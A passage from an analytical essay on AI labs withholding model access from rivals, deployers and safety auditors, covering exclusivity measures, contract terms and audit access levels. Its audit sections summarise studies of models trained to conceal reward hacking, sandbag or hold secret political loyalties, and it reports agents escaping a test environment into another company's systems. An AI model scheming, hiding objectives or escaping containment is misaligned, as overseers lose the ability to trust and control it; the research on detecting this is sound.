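The exclusivity figure of 0.95 can't be right. It would mean that about 15,000 of Anthropic's more than 300,000 business customers had access, when Besanson counts about 12 partners and the true number was around 50. Exclusivity was above 0.999. Correcting the figure hardly changes the product, but it exposes a weakness in the measure, which gives a bakery without access the same weight as a security firm without access. As a result, the measure barely changed when the number of partners quadrupled in June.

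The tier gap has a different problem. It compares the restricted model only with the same lab's next-best model, but a security firm that Anthropic turned away would care about the best model it could get from anyone. By June OpenAI was offering vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails, so the gap for that firm was probably smaller than Besanson's range.

Besanson's Proposition 5 holds that a lab gains more from foreclosure as the tier gap widens, if it excludes any customers, and as it excludes more customers, if there is a gap. The proof is based on the argument that a company without the better model makes a worse product and loses customers, some of them to the lab. It leaves out the fees the lab could have charged that company for the better model. In the vertical arithmetic, those fees were the 10 the lab lost on each of the rival's customers. If they didn't matter,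 a lab with its own products would always do best by keeping its strongest model from everyone else, and Anthropic would have had no commercial reason to release Fable 5. The proposition is better read as describing the lab's gain before subtracting lost fees.

Besanson accepts that a restriction can still benefit society if an open release would do serious harm and the restriction prevents much of it, but considers a restriction that prevents almost none of the harm to be foreclosure disguised as safety. Because it is hard to observe how much harm a release would do and how much a restriction would prevent, Besanson would presume a restriction legitimate if the lab meets three conditions. The lab must publish its reason in advance. It must admit everyone with a comparable legitimate need, without excluding competitors on commercial grounds. It must also publish the technical conditions for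 a wider release and review them periodically.

Besanson judged in April that Glasswing met all three, which seems generous. Anthropic clearly published its reason. On the partner set, Besanson relies on the presence of Google and Microsoft, though the same paper states that Microsoft has no foundation model of its own. Their presence doesn't establish that Anthropic admitted everyone with a comparable need. On the release path, the April announcement gave a goal and named the obstacle, but set no standard for the safeguards and no review dates. Anthropic then moved faster than the announcement required.

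### Two invented labs

Suppose a lab sells its own code scanner and offers a powerful hacking model only to vetted security firms. Twenty firms apply and all pass the same checks, but the lab rejects the one its main rival owns. The lab has published a true reason for the restriction and a sensible release path, so it fails only the condition about the partner set. If it has 1,000 customers, rejecting that firm raises partner exclusivity from 0.980 to 0.981, so Besanson's measure would hardly change.

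If a lab has given nineteen firms access to its model, refusing a twentieth that is just as careful adds nothing to safety. The lab might answer that the twentieth firm's owner trains AI models and could copy this one, which may be true. An investigator would then ask whether the lab had admitted other firms with similar owners, and whether it had offered the twentieth firm more limited access, such as finished reports without direct use of the model.

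A second lab admits a broad group of partners and promises a general release once its safeguards block 99 per cent of hostile requests in a standard test. When the safeguards meet that target, the lab raises it to 99.9 per cent, and when they meet the new target, it adds another test. The lab always has a published reason for the restriction and a published path to general release, so an inspector who looked only once would approve.

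A lab may have a good reason to raise the target, such as testers discovering a new kind of attack. Its records should show whether that happened before the target changed. It also matters whether the lab's own products use the model in the meantime. If they do, each delay extends their lead over everyone else's. A lab whose products also have to wait loses money with each delay, so it has little reason to stall.

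### Equal treatment, narrower limits and timing

Anthropic has a product of this kind, Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches. Anthropic released it shortly before the June expansion of Glasswing, and it first ran on models that anyone could buy. On August 21 Anthropic let it run on Mythos 5, the restricted successor to Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains why the company considered it safe to offer the model through security tools. The greatest risk, it argues, comes from people who can prompt the model directly and steer it towards an attack. Someone who receives only a patch or an alert can do much less harm. Restricting direct prompting is a narrower limit than keeping the model from everyone outside a chosen group, and the argument applies equally well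 to other companies' security tools. Yet Claude Security's enterprise customers got Mythos 5 on the day of the announcement, while Anthropic said it was "coming soon" to partners' tools.

The difference could easily be innocent. Anthropic already knew how its own product handled the model's output, while each partner had to do engineering work and satisfy Anthropic that its protections against misuse were adequate. That would explain a delay of a few weeks but would not easily explain one of many months, particularly for partners that had already built tools on Claude Opus. Claude Security has since moved to a newer version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, so an investigator could compare how long partners waited for each model to see whether the delay shrinks with practice.

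Timing can also make a safety restriction look exclusionary. In its June 2 announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had "yet to develop" safeguards strong enough for a general release, but it released Fable 5 a week later. Outside testers had been attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, so those safeguards must have existed in some form on June 2. Their breadth explains the quick release more plausibly than the suspicion that Anthropic had overstated the obstacle to make its restriction look necessary. Anthropic told Axios that it had made Fable 5 deliberately conservative, and it is easier to block nearly all security work than to separate defenders from attackers. Anthropic also had little to gain from one more week of exclusivity.

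### A limit aimed at other AI developers

Fable 5 had another restriction, which applied to people doing the same work as Anthropic. In the system card, a 319-page document on the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5 would give weaker help with requests aimed at developing frontier language models. Anthropic would weaken the answers without telling the user, for example by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal signals. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

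Anthropic's stated reason for the limit, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, was concern about speeding up other developers "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Whatever the motive, the limit was quality discrimination, and customers could not have detected it from the model's answers. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Within two days Anthropic apologised and made the limit visible, but kept it in place.

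In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, Mowshowitz suspects that the restriction has both competitive and safety motives but still considers it legitimate. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison quotes, proposed a stricter test, under which a lab that has the best model and wants AI development to slow down should stop its own staff from using that model.

As Anthropic described it, the limit depends on what the user asks for, so a developer as careful as Anthropic gets the same weakened help as a reckless one. Anthropic could reply that it worries only about developers with weaker safeguards than its own, but in that case the limit should depend on a developer's safeguards.

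### Distrust, copying and scarce capacity

OpenAI cited distrust of Cursor's new owner and gave notice soon after the purchase. That timing is consistent with the stated reason, but also with a wish to weaken a competitor that had just become richer. OpenAI's treatment of other customers whose owners broke its terms would be better evidence. The December agreement suggests that a narrower remedy than cutting off access may have been possible.

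A lab may also refuse access because it fears a customer will distill its model. The customer would get much of the benefit of the lab's research without paying for it, and the copy might lack the original's safeguards. But heavy use is poor evidence of copying, because a busy code editor normally produces an enormous number of outputs. Long runs of systematic questions that no programmer would ask are better evidence. A lab that refuses all access on this ground should be able to explain why a filter like Fable 5's wouldn't be enough.

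Scarce capacity is probably the easiest reason to verify for anyone who can see the lab's records. A lab with a real shortage would normally ration access by a rule unrelated to competition, such as price or contract length, and restore service when it gets more computers. The explanation is much weaker if the lab signed up similar customers or raised its own subscribers' limits in the same weeks that it restricted access. If Anthropic had given capacity as its only reason for restricting Windsurf, outsiders would have had little evidence to judge that reason by, except that access returned after OpenAI's attempt to buy Windsurf failed.

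## How much access a safety audit needs

Withholding an input forecloses a rival only if the rival can't replace it. Independent evaluators aren't rivals, but the same test separates refusals that would stop an audit from those that would only make it harder. Only the lab can supply its model, but an audit also needs test questions, computing power, expert time and records of what the model has done, which an auditor can sometimes get elsewhere.

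### What only the lab can supply

Brundage and colleagues list more than thirty sources of information an auditor might want, from API queries to board meeting minutes. The table covers eight of them and adds permission to publish.

| What the auditor needs | Question it helps to answer | Substitute if the lab refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Queries at scale | How often does the model behave badly? | A paid account, after release and within its rate limits |
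| A version without added safeguards | What could the model do if the safeguards failed? | Attempts to get past the safeguards, which may miss some abilities |
| Reasoning traces | Did the model fail at a task or hold back? | Asking the model to explain itself, which is unreliable |
| Internal activations | Does the model process a lie differently from the truth? | None for a closed model |
| Weights, or permission to fine-tune | Does the model have abilities that more training would bring out? | None for a closed model, unless the lab sells fine-tuning |
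| Training records | Did the model learn something harmful, and from what? | Public datasets, if the lab used them |
| Usage logs | What happens when real people use the model? | Logs from deployers or volunteers, covering only their own use |
| Incident records | What went wrong, and how did the lab respond? | Victims' records, complaints and press reports |
| Permission to publish | Can anyone outside the lab learn the result? | Testing without signing a confidentiality agreement |

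Anyone can buy an account and query a model once it is on sale, but an auditor may need more queries than the account allows. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts, an auditor who tries 100 times has a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it. With 3,000 attempts, that chance falls to 5 per cent. Charnock and colleagues warn that rate limits can leave evaluators with too few answers for a statistically significant result.

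An ordinary account also doesn't give auditors access to a model before release, when a bad result could still change the lab's plans. Only the lab can grant that access, and it may not allow much time. Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones.

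After release, customers can use the model only with its safeguards in place. Anyone testing Fable 5's hacking ability through a normal account would often be testing the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead. To learn what Fable 5 could do if an attacker got past the classifiers, an auditor needs a version without those classifiers, preferably one not trained to refuse harmful requests. Reasoning traces also help, since they can show whether a model lacks an ability or is deliberately underperforming.

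An auditor rarely needs a copy of a model's weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes ways to study a model's internals while the weights stay on the lab's servers. Auditors could send their analyses through a special interface or work at the lab's offices. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have tried out secure hardware that protects both sides' secrets during an evaluation, though Brundage and colleagues report that the trials covered only small systems that were not in production. These methods weaken the objection that deep access would expose a lab's most valuable asset, but they don't remove it, because some kinds of internal data would let an outsider reconstruct the weights. All of these methods also need the lab's cooperation.

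### The 2024 dispute over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. At the time, outside auditors of the leading closed models mostly had this kind of access. A language model has so many possible inputs that an auditor can test only a tiny fraction of them, and finding no problem in that fraction is weak evidence about the rest.

An auditor with black-box access can test whether a model changes its answers to please liberal or conservative users only by comparing its answers to many prompts. An auditor who can see the model's activations, its internal signals, can check whether they contain any trace of the user's politics. Finding no trace is stronger evidence than any number of reassuring examples, because the model can't adjust its answers to information it doesn't have.

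Casper and colleagues also asked for "outside-the-box" access, meaning training data, code, documentation and the results of internal tests. They acknowledged that some black-box attacks on language models were competitive with white-box ones. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed on an open model and then tried on the closed one. An open model can therefore sometimes substitute for access to a closed model's internals, at least for finding weaknesses.

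In mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a practising auditor of algorithms rejects the argument that audits need more than black-box access. On this view, an audit should establish whether a system is harming people, and the engineers who fix it can work out why. Auditors also don't need to invent test inputs, because past data shows how the system treated real people.

An audit of past usage data works well for a system that has already made thousands of decisions about loans or medical care, but less well for a model whose worst behaviour may be rare or may not have happened yet. The auditor gets the data from companies that agree to provide it or from regulators that insist on it. The audit doesn't need access to the model's internals, but it still depends on usage logs, which the company controls.

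*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), by Cen and Alur, argues that an audit needs at least black-box access, because outputs are concrete evidence about the actual system. A lab's documents might describe a different model from the one its customers use, so an auditor who had every document but couldn't query the model could miss something obvious.

### Searching for hidden objectives

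An auditing game tests the value of access more directly. Researchers secretly train a flaw into a model and challenge other people to find it. In a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, the model had learned to exploit weaknesses in how its trainers scored it, and to conceal this. Three of the four teams discovered this objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed had only API access (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*).

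The result supports Casper and colleagues, but it comes from one game with one API-only team, which may have been unlucky. The successful teams also had both the weights and the training data, so the comparison can't show which mattered more.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which let them repeat the search thousands of times. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent questioned each model with different sets of tools and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

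With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The three best tools were all black-box and raised the success rate to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent. Each used a second AI model to write many varied prompts. One tool had the audited model continue raw text outside the chat format, another had it write the user's next message, and the third supplied the opening words of the audited model's reply. Without the second model, the same techniques worked no better than ordinary chat.

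White-box tools helped on some models but did worse than the best black-box ones. One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find it, but the tool that generates user messages revealed it in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. On the models hardest to audit, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

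These results weaken the claim that auditors generally need white-box access, but not the claim that they need the lab's help. The three best tools require control over the prompt's format, which an ordinary chat product doesn't provide. A lab could leave that control out of its API and still say anyone was free to test the model. The agent was also poor at using the white-box tools' output, and skilled people might get more from it.

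Black-box methods may work best on models that are honest about themselves. In *Pando* (2026), another set of tests on specially trained models, black-box prompting matched or beat every white-box method when the models explained their decisions faithfully. But an auditor looking for deception can't assume such honesty. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) found that black-box testing did not reliably show whether models were hiding abilities, but fine-tuning the models brought the abilities out. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that black-box audits missed a model's secret loyalty to a politician until the auditors knew whom it favoured, though checking the training data did flag the problem.

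Casper and colleagues therefore seem to have been right that black-box access isn't enough when a model may be concealing something. But the later evidence supports reading activations less strongly than it supports fine-tuning the model and examining its training records.

### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues asked whether an auditor who can't get more access could make up for it with more queries or more computing power. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to carry out an audit, and varied its access, data and computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. The next level added the numerical scores behind the answer. Further levels added the model's hidden layers, the successive stages of processing inside it, one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output. They measured data by the number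 of queries or transcripts and computing power by the size of the probe.

In the first task, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference in how often a model gives a yes answer to two groups of people. If a model approves 60 per cent of one group's loan applications and 45 per cent of another's, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers (here, models that give yes-or-no answers) on artificial data. The probe estimated each gap from 4 to 100 answers and had 500 to 200,000 parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns).

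A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is unsurprising because a fairness gap depends only on the model's answers, which the auditor already has.

The second task was to catch a dishonest developer. Suppose an auditor asks how a lender's model treats an applicant whom the model rejects, and the lender reports the model's answer for a similar applicant whom the model accepts. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers and up to 1,400 queries to each. They scored the probe by how often it rated a manipulated answer more suspicious than an honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

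A probe given only yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, however much data and computing power it had. Averaged over all amounts of data and computing power, adding the number behind each answer raised the score by 0.08, and adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, probably because it keeps details of the input that later layers lose. With all of this access, the average was still only about 0.69, though that includes probes given a single query per model. More queries improved the score up to about 100 per model, but larger probes rarely did.

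In this experiment, the dishonest developer hands over real activations for the wrong input. A more determined developer might fake the activations too. Goyal and colleagues think that faking activations across many layers would be harder than changing one answer, but an auditor who distrusts a lab would still want proof that the activations were real.

The third task used four open-weight language models, from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models had judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had such instructions and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise got right. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instructions, and learned from 100 to 3,000 labelled transcripts. These are its approximate average scores, on the same scale as before:

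| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Giving the probe the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average across all amounts of data. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035. A lab could therefore provide most of the access needed for lie detection by sharing one layer's activations, without sharing the weights.

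Goyal and colleagues describe the trade-off between resources as an exchange rate. In the table, using thirty times as many transcripts makes up for most, but not quite all, of what an auditor loses without access to a hidden layer. On the Mistral model, more data could make up for all of it. For an auditor who sees only yes-or-no answers, no amount of data or computing power helped catch dishonest developers, so there is no exchange rate. For fairness, access helped so little that a lab would have almost nothing to trade.

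Auditors and labs could use such rates in negotiations, but they have several reasons not to rely on these particular numbers. The classifiers in the first two tasks take five inputs and have fewer than 900 parameters each. The largest fairness probe was over 200 times the size of the model it audited, whereas a probe used to audit a frontier model will be far smaller than the model. The published trade-off charts also show the best of 64 runs, chosen by their results on the test data, and a real auditor couldn't choose that way. However, a better probe might do more with the same resources.

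The lie detectors also did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind of lie the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts often made this slightly worse, perhaps because the probes were learning the peculiarities of one kind of lie. An auditor of a frontier model probably won't know in advance which kind of lie to expect.

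The rates also differ between models. Using only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's. Calculating the rate for a closed model would require full access to it, so the lab would have to grant that access before anyone knew how useful it was. The experiments also leave out weights, training records and usage logs, which may be the hardest to replace.

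### Where the lab's consent is indispensable

An auditor doesn't need special permission or the lab's help to test how a released product behaves. As long as the lab leaves the account open, someone with a paid account can measure whether a chatbot treats two groups differently or how often it gives dangerous advice, and can buy more queries to get a more precise answer. Brundage and colleagues estimate very roughly that a basic audit lasting from several weeks to a few months costs $300,000 to $600,000, which a charity or a government could pay.

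Auditors need even less consent from the developer to test open-weight models, unless the audit depends on the developer's training records. But they learn little about OpenAI's closed flagship models by testing its open-weight gpt-oss models.

Without the lab's consent, outsiders can't test a closed model before release, reliably estimate what it could do without its safeguards, or audit the lab's own conduct. Brundage and colleagues say that a basic audit can detect dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, but not undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment or gaps between a lab's documents and its practice. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the only outside investigation took place at OpenAI's offices.

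An outsider with a paid account might find a hidden objective in a model, and a single convincing example could be enough to prove that the model is dangerous. Ruling out hidden objectives is much harder, and even full access may not be enough. A lab that refuses deep access therefore stops outsiders from independently confirming many claims that its model is safe, even though they may still find evidence that it is dangerous. This gives a lab that believes its model is safe a reason to let evaluators in.

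## Denying a rival deployer the access its safety audit needs

A lab could keep selling its model to a rival deployer but refuse to help with the rival's safety audit. The rival might then lose customers who insist on an audit, and some of them might buy the lab's own product. The argument that this would work as a form of foreclosure has five premises:

1. Customers or regulators require an outside audit of the rival's product.
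2. Part of that audit needs the lab's consent.
3. The lab can refuse or delay its consent without ending supply.
4. Refusal moves customers to the lab's own product.
5. Nothing compels the lab to consent.

Any of the five premises may be false, and the first and fourth are particularly hard to satisfy together. But if all five hold, refusing an audit can be profitable even when cutting the rival off would lose money.

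### Eight hospitals

Suppose a rival sells a medical assistant that runs on the lab's model, and the lab sells its own medical assistant too. (OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) include a clause for its product in this market, ChatGPT for Healthcare.) Eight hospitals want the rival's assistant but won't sign without an outside audit. The auditor asks the lab for a version of the model without its added safeguards and for records of past incidents. The lab refuses, and the rival loses all eight contracts.

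The lab would have earned a margin of $30,000 a year on the model use under each of the eight contracts, so it loses $240,000. It earns $100,000 on each hospital that buys the lab's assistant instead. If it wins four of the eight, it earns $400,000 and comes out $160,000 ahead. Winning three would gain it $60,000, and winning two would lose it $40,000. It breaks even at an average of 2.4, or 30 per cent of the lost contracts, the threshold that the vertical arithmetic gives for these margins.

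Refusing audit access, like slowing service, can cost the lab less than cutting the rival off, because the rival keeps paying the lab to serve its other customers. Suppose the rival also serves 40 clinics that don't ask for an audit, and the hospitals behave the same way whether the lab refuses access or cuts the rival off. If the lab cut it off, the rival would move to another lab's model and keep 30 of the clinics, and five of the ten that left would buy the lab's assistant.

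| | Refusing the audit | Cutting the rival off |
|---|---|---|
| Margin lost on eight hospitals | −$240,000 | −$240,000 |
| Earned on four hospitals won | +$400,000 | +$400,000 |
| Margin lost on 40 clinics | $0 | −$1,200,000 |
| Earned on five clinics won | $0 | +$500,000 |
| Result | +$160,000 | −$540,000 |

The lab gains even more if the other four hospitals choose assistants from other companies that use its model, because it would then recover $120,000 in fees. It may not have to refuse the auditor access. If the hospitals choose a supplier in six weeks and the lab takes ten weeks to answer the auditor, the rival still loses the contracts, and the lab can say it was cooperating.

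But the rival might respond to a refusal by moving its clinics to a more helpful lab. That would cost the first lab $1.2 million a year, so a 14 per cent chance of the move is enough to cancel the expected gain.

The lab could also sell its help. If the rival would earn $50,000 on each hospital, the audit is worth $400,000 to the rival, while refusing is worth $160,000 to the lab. Any fee between those amounts leaves both companies better off than a refusal. This is the Chicago School's argument about inputs, applied to an audit. The argument might fail here because a lab would find it awkward to charge $160,000 for a few weeks of staff time and call the charge a safety measure. If the lab did charge that much, the rival would have to recover the money from hospitals or accept a lower profit.

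### Whether hospitals would insist

A hospital may be satisfied with the lab's own documents. Anthropic offers audit reports to its customers' security, legal and procurement teams through an online compliance centre. In its May 2025 services agreement, OpenAI promises customers a copy of its latest audit reports on request, up to once a year. OpenAI's reports cover its security controls, so a hospital can't learn from them how often the model suggests a dangerous dose. But labs also publish reports on how their models behave, such as Fable 5's system card. A hospital could reasonably decide that such a report, along with the rival's own tests, is enough, which would leave the lab with nothing useful to withhold.

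The rival may still have trouble sharing some of these documents. OpenAI treats its audit reports as confidential, and customers may share them only with affiliates, employees, contractors and agents who need to know. An auditor working for the rival probably counts as a contractor, but a hospital probably doesn't, so it would have to ask OpenAI for the report directly.

If the hospitals do insist on an outside audit because they don't trust what the lab says about its model, they have the same reason to distrust the lab's assistant, which runs on that model. If they apply their rule evenly, the lab's assistant fails too, and the lab wins none of the eight contracts. It might even do worse than other bidders, because the hospitals know it turned an auditor away.

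This is probably the most serious weakness in the argument, but the argument could still hold in two cases. Hospitals may accept a famous lab's word about its own assistant while demanding proof from a start-up. Or the lab may let an auditor examine the model when auditing the lab's own product, but keep the findings from the rival. Hospitals would then see a complete audit only for the lab's assistant.

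A lab has a weaker defense when it withholds findings it already has. The auditor has already examined the model, so sharing a summary would take little staff time and reveal little that is secret. The lab might still say, perhaps correctly, that the audit covered the model only with the prompts and safeguards of its own product. But confidentiality is a poor explanation if the lab sends the summary within a week to the auditor of a bank it doesn't compete with and never sends it to the rival's auditor.

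### What the rival can test by itself

The rival's auditor can test the finished assistant without special help from the lab. The auditor can send it thousands of invented patient cases through the API, have doctors check the answers, and read the rival's own prompts, logs and complaints. These checks probably cover most of what a hospital cares about, since the finished assistant is what affects patients, not the model alone. For many products, a hospital would have no good reason to ask for the deeper tests that need the lab's help.

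But even ordinary testing depends partly on what the lab tolerates. A hospital might want to know whether a determined user can talk the assistant into recommending a lethal dose. OpenAI's 2025 agreement forbids customers to bypass its safety mitigations or rate limits, so an auditor who got the assistant to do this might break the agreement. The rival is responsible for all activity under its account, and OpenAI may suspend it for violations. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) had a similar rule about safety features. It also barred customers from using the API in clinical practice, which ruled out offering this medical assistant through it.

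A rival that can run safety tests may still need permission to give an outside auditor the transcripts. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* forbid customers to disclose a preview product's output to a third party without Google's permission, although a list of models is exempt.

Privacy settings can also leave an auditor without records. A medical company that competes with the lab may prefer a service under which the lab deletes patients' data almost immediately. SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI) offers one, but SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) warn that the service may limit a customer's ability to respond to audits that require historical data. The company can solve this by keeping its own copies, but it has to start doing so before the audit.

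The lab can also change the model after the audit. OpenAI promises to notify customers of an update only if it materially reduces what the service can do. An update that made the model slightly more willing to suggest a diagnosis might not require notice, but it could make the audit out of date. The rival can repeat its own tests after each update, but it can't promise a hospital that the audited version will stay available unless the lab has made the rival the same promise.

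### What the contracts allow

Labs can refuse to help with an audit while continuing to sell the model. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* describes optional programmes that give approved customers models, features or configurations that others can't use. Anthropic may suspend, change or end a programme, or remove one customer from it, with whatever notice that programme's terms specify. A version of the model with fewer safeguards could easily belong in such a programme. A rival whose application failed would keep its ordinary API access.

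A large deployer may be able to prevent this by making help with audits a condition of signing, but a start-up will probably have to accept the standard terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, are the strictest on competing products of the three sets below.

| Company | Competing products and models | Testing | Ending supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | No building a competing product or service, unless Anthropic approves | No exception for benchmarking or safety tests in the clause on competing products | 30 days' notice, no reason needed |
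| OpenAI, May 2025 | No using outputs to develop competing AI models, with some exceptions | No bypassing safety mitigations or rate limits | If the customer doesn't fix a serious breach within 30 days |
| SpaceXSI, October 2026 | No training AI models on outputs, unless the order form allows it | May block particular inputs or outputs if it suspects a violation | 30 days' notice, no reason needed |

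These terms change fairly often. xAI's *Terms of Service* of June 2025 barred customers from using its services to help develop similar or competing products without approval, but the general restrictions in the October 2026 version omit that clause. ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents, dates OpenAI's current business terms to January 1, 2026. A copy of OpenAI's agreement that a reseller saved in May 2026 has the same restrictions as the 2025 version, but other clauses may have changed.

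OpenAI's restriction applies to models, so it doesn't stop a deployer from selling a medical assistant that competes with ChatGPT for Healthcare. Anthropic's covers products and services, so a rival deployer may need its approval from the start. None of the clauses in the table obliges a lab to help with a customer's audit. In two of the three cases, a rival that complains about a refusal also risks losing its contract, because the lab can end it in a month without giving a reason.

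A promise to help would be safer than no promise, but under the standard terms the rival could do little if the lab broke it. Anthropic's terms exclude compensation for lost profits and contracts, and limit other damages to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, so the rival couldn't recover the value of the eight hospital contracts. It could ask a court to order the lab to keep its promise, but the hospitals might have signed with someone else before the court ruled. OpenAI's 2025 agreement has similar limits but lifts them for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, which might help a rival that could prove the refusal was deliberate. Legislation or competition law could require a lab to consent whatever its contract said, so the claim that nothing compels it may be false in some countries.

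### Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2025

The closest real case involved a competing lab rather than a deployer. On August 1, 2025, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5, WIRED reported that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's API access to Claude.

Anthropic spokesman Christopher Nulty said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code ahead of the GPT-5 launch and called this "a direct violation of our terms of service". *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) quotes the clause Anthropic relied on, which bans building competing products and models.

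OpenAI described its use of Claude differently. Its chief communications officer, Hannah Wong, said it was standard in the industry to evaluate other companies' systems to measure progress and improve safety. She said OpenAI respected the decision but found it disappointing, since Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

Both accounts could be true. According to WIRED's sources, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding and creative writing. It also tested how Claude responded to prompts about child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation. According to an extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*, the results helped OpenAI adjust its own models. A competitor that runs a safety test and then uses the results to improve its product is both evaluating a model and developing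 one. A rival deployer's audit would also serve both purposes, because the rival would fix whatever the auditor found.

Nulty said Anthropic would continue to ensure that OpenAI had API access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. This public commitment to let a direct competitor test its models counts against the idea that labs will refuse such requests whenever they can. But The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* notes that Anthropic did not clarify whether OpenAI would still qualify for this access. Nulty also did not explain in his statement how Anthropic would separate a coding benchmark from product development, or whether OpenAI could use the results to improve its models. A large lab can wait for these answers, but a deployer with hospitals waiting for an audit might not be able to.

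On August 27 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of a joint exercise in which each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models. The testing came before the cut-off, so it shows that Anthropic was willing to let a competitor test its models before the dispute, but not that it kept its word afterwards. Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, reports that Anthropic revoked the access of another team at OpenAI shortly after the research. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the two events were unrelated. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said after the cut-off that he wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access to Claude.

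OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API. Both labs relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI compared the results with those of four of its own models, including o3 and o4-mini. GPT-5 was not yet out, so Anthropic did not test it.

Neither company's models did consistently better. In one test of whether a model could keep a password secret, both Claude models and o3 had perfect scores. In a harder example, Opus 4's reasoning identified an attempt to trick it and concluded that it should not reveal the password, but its answer revealed it anyway. The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to get past their safety training. On questions designed to expose invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's two models answered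 more often and made more mistakes.

OpenAI warned against treating these results as a fair comparison. For one set of tests, people had searched for conversations that made particular OpenAI models misbehave, and OpenAI replayed those conversations to Claude. Claude may have had different weaknesses that they didn't reveal. OpenAI also knew its own models much better than it knew Claude. A competitor's findings can therefore be useful even if they aren't a good basis for ranking products, which matters if a lab objects that a rival's audit would be biased.

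Both labs got something from testing each other's models. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation and help with misuse, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. OpenAI said the tests identified several areas for improvement, mostly ones it was already working on, and that some of Anthropic's scenarios were outside its usual range.

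A rival deployer without its own frontier model can't offer the lab a similar exchange. It can offer only its fees and perhaps some useful findings about how the model behaves in a hospital. But the exercise involved fairly modest access. Each lab learned a good deal without getting the other's weights, so a lab could probably give a deployer's auditor the same kind of access without much technical difficulty.

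None of the accounts of the Windsurf, Cursor and OpenAI disputes describes a lab refusing a rival deployer access for a safety audit, so the case for expecting such refusals rests on incentives and contract terms. A refusal might not become public, though. OpenAI's 2025 agreement bars each party from making any public statement about their relationship without the other's written permission, so a deployer would need OpenAI's consent to announce a refusal.

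## Blocking or steering independent evaluators

An independent evaluator has no customers for a lab to win. If Anthropic denied METR access, no subscriber would move to Claude Code, so the gain in the vertical arithmetic would be zero. Anthropic would also lose almost no fees because, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, labs usually give METR free access. Refusing an evaluator is therefore not foreclosure in the strict sense, and a lab that does it must have another motive.

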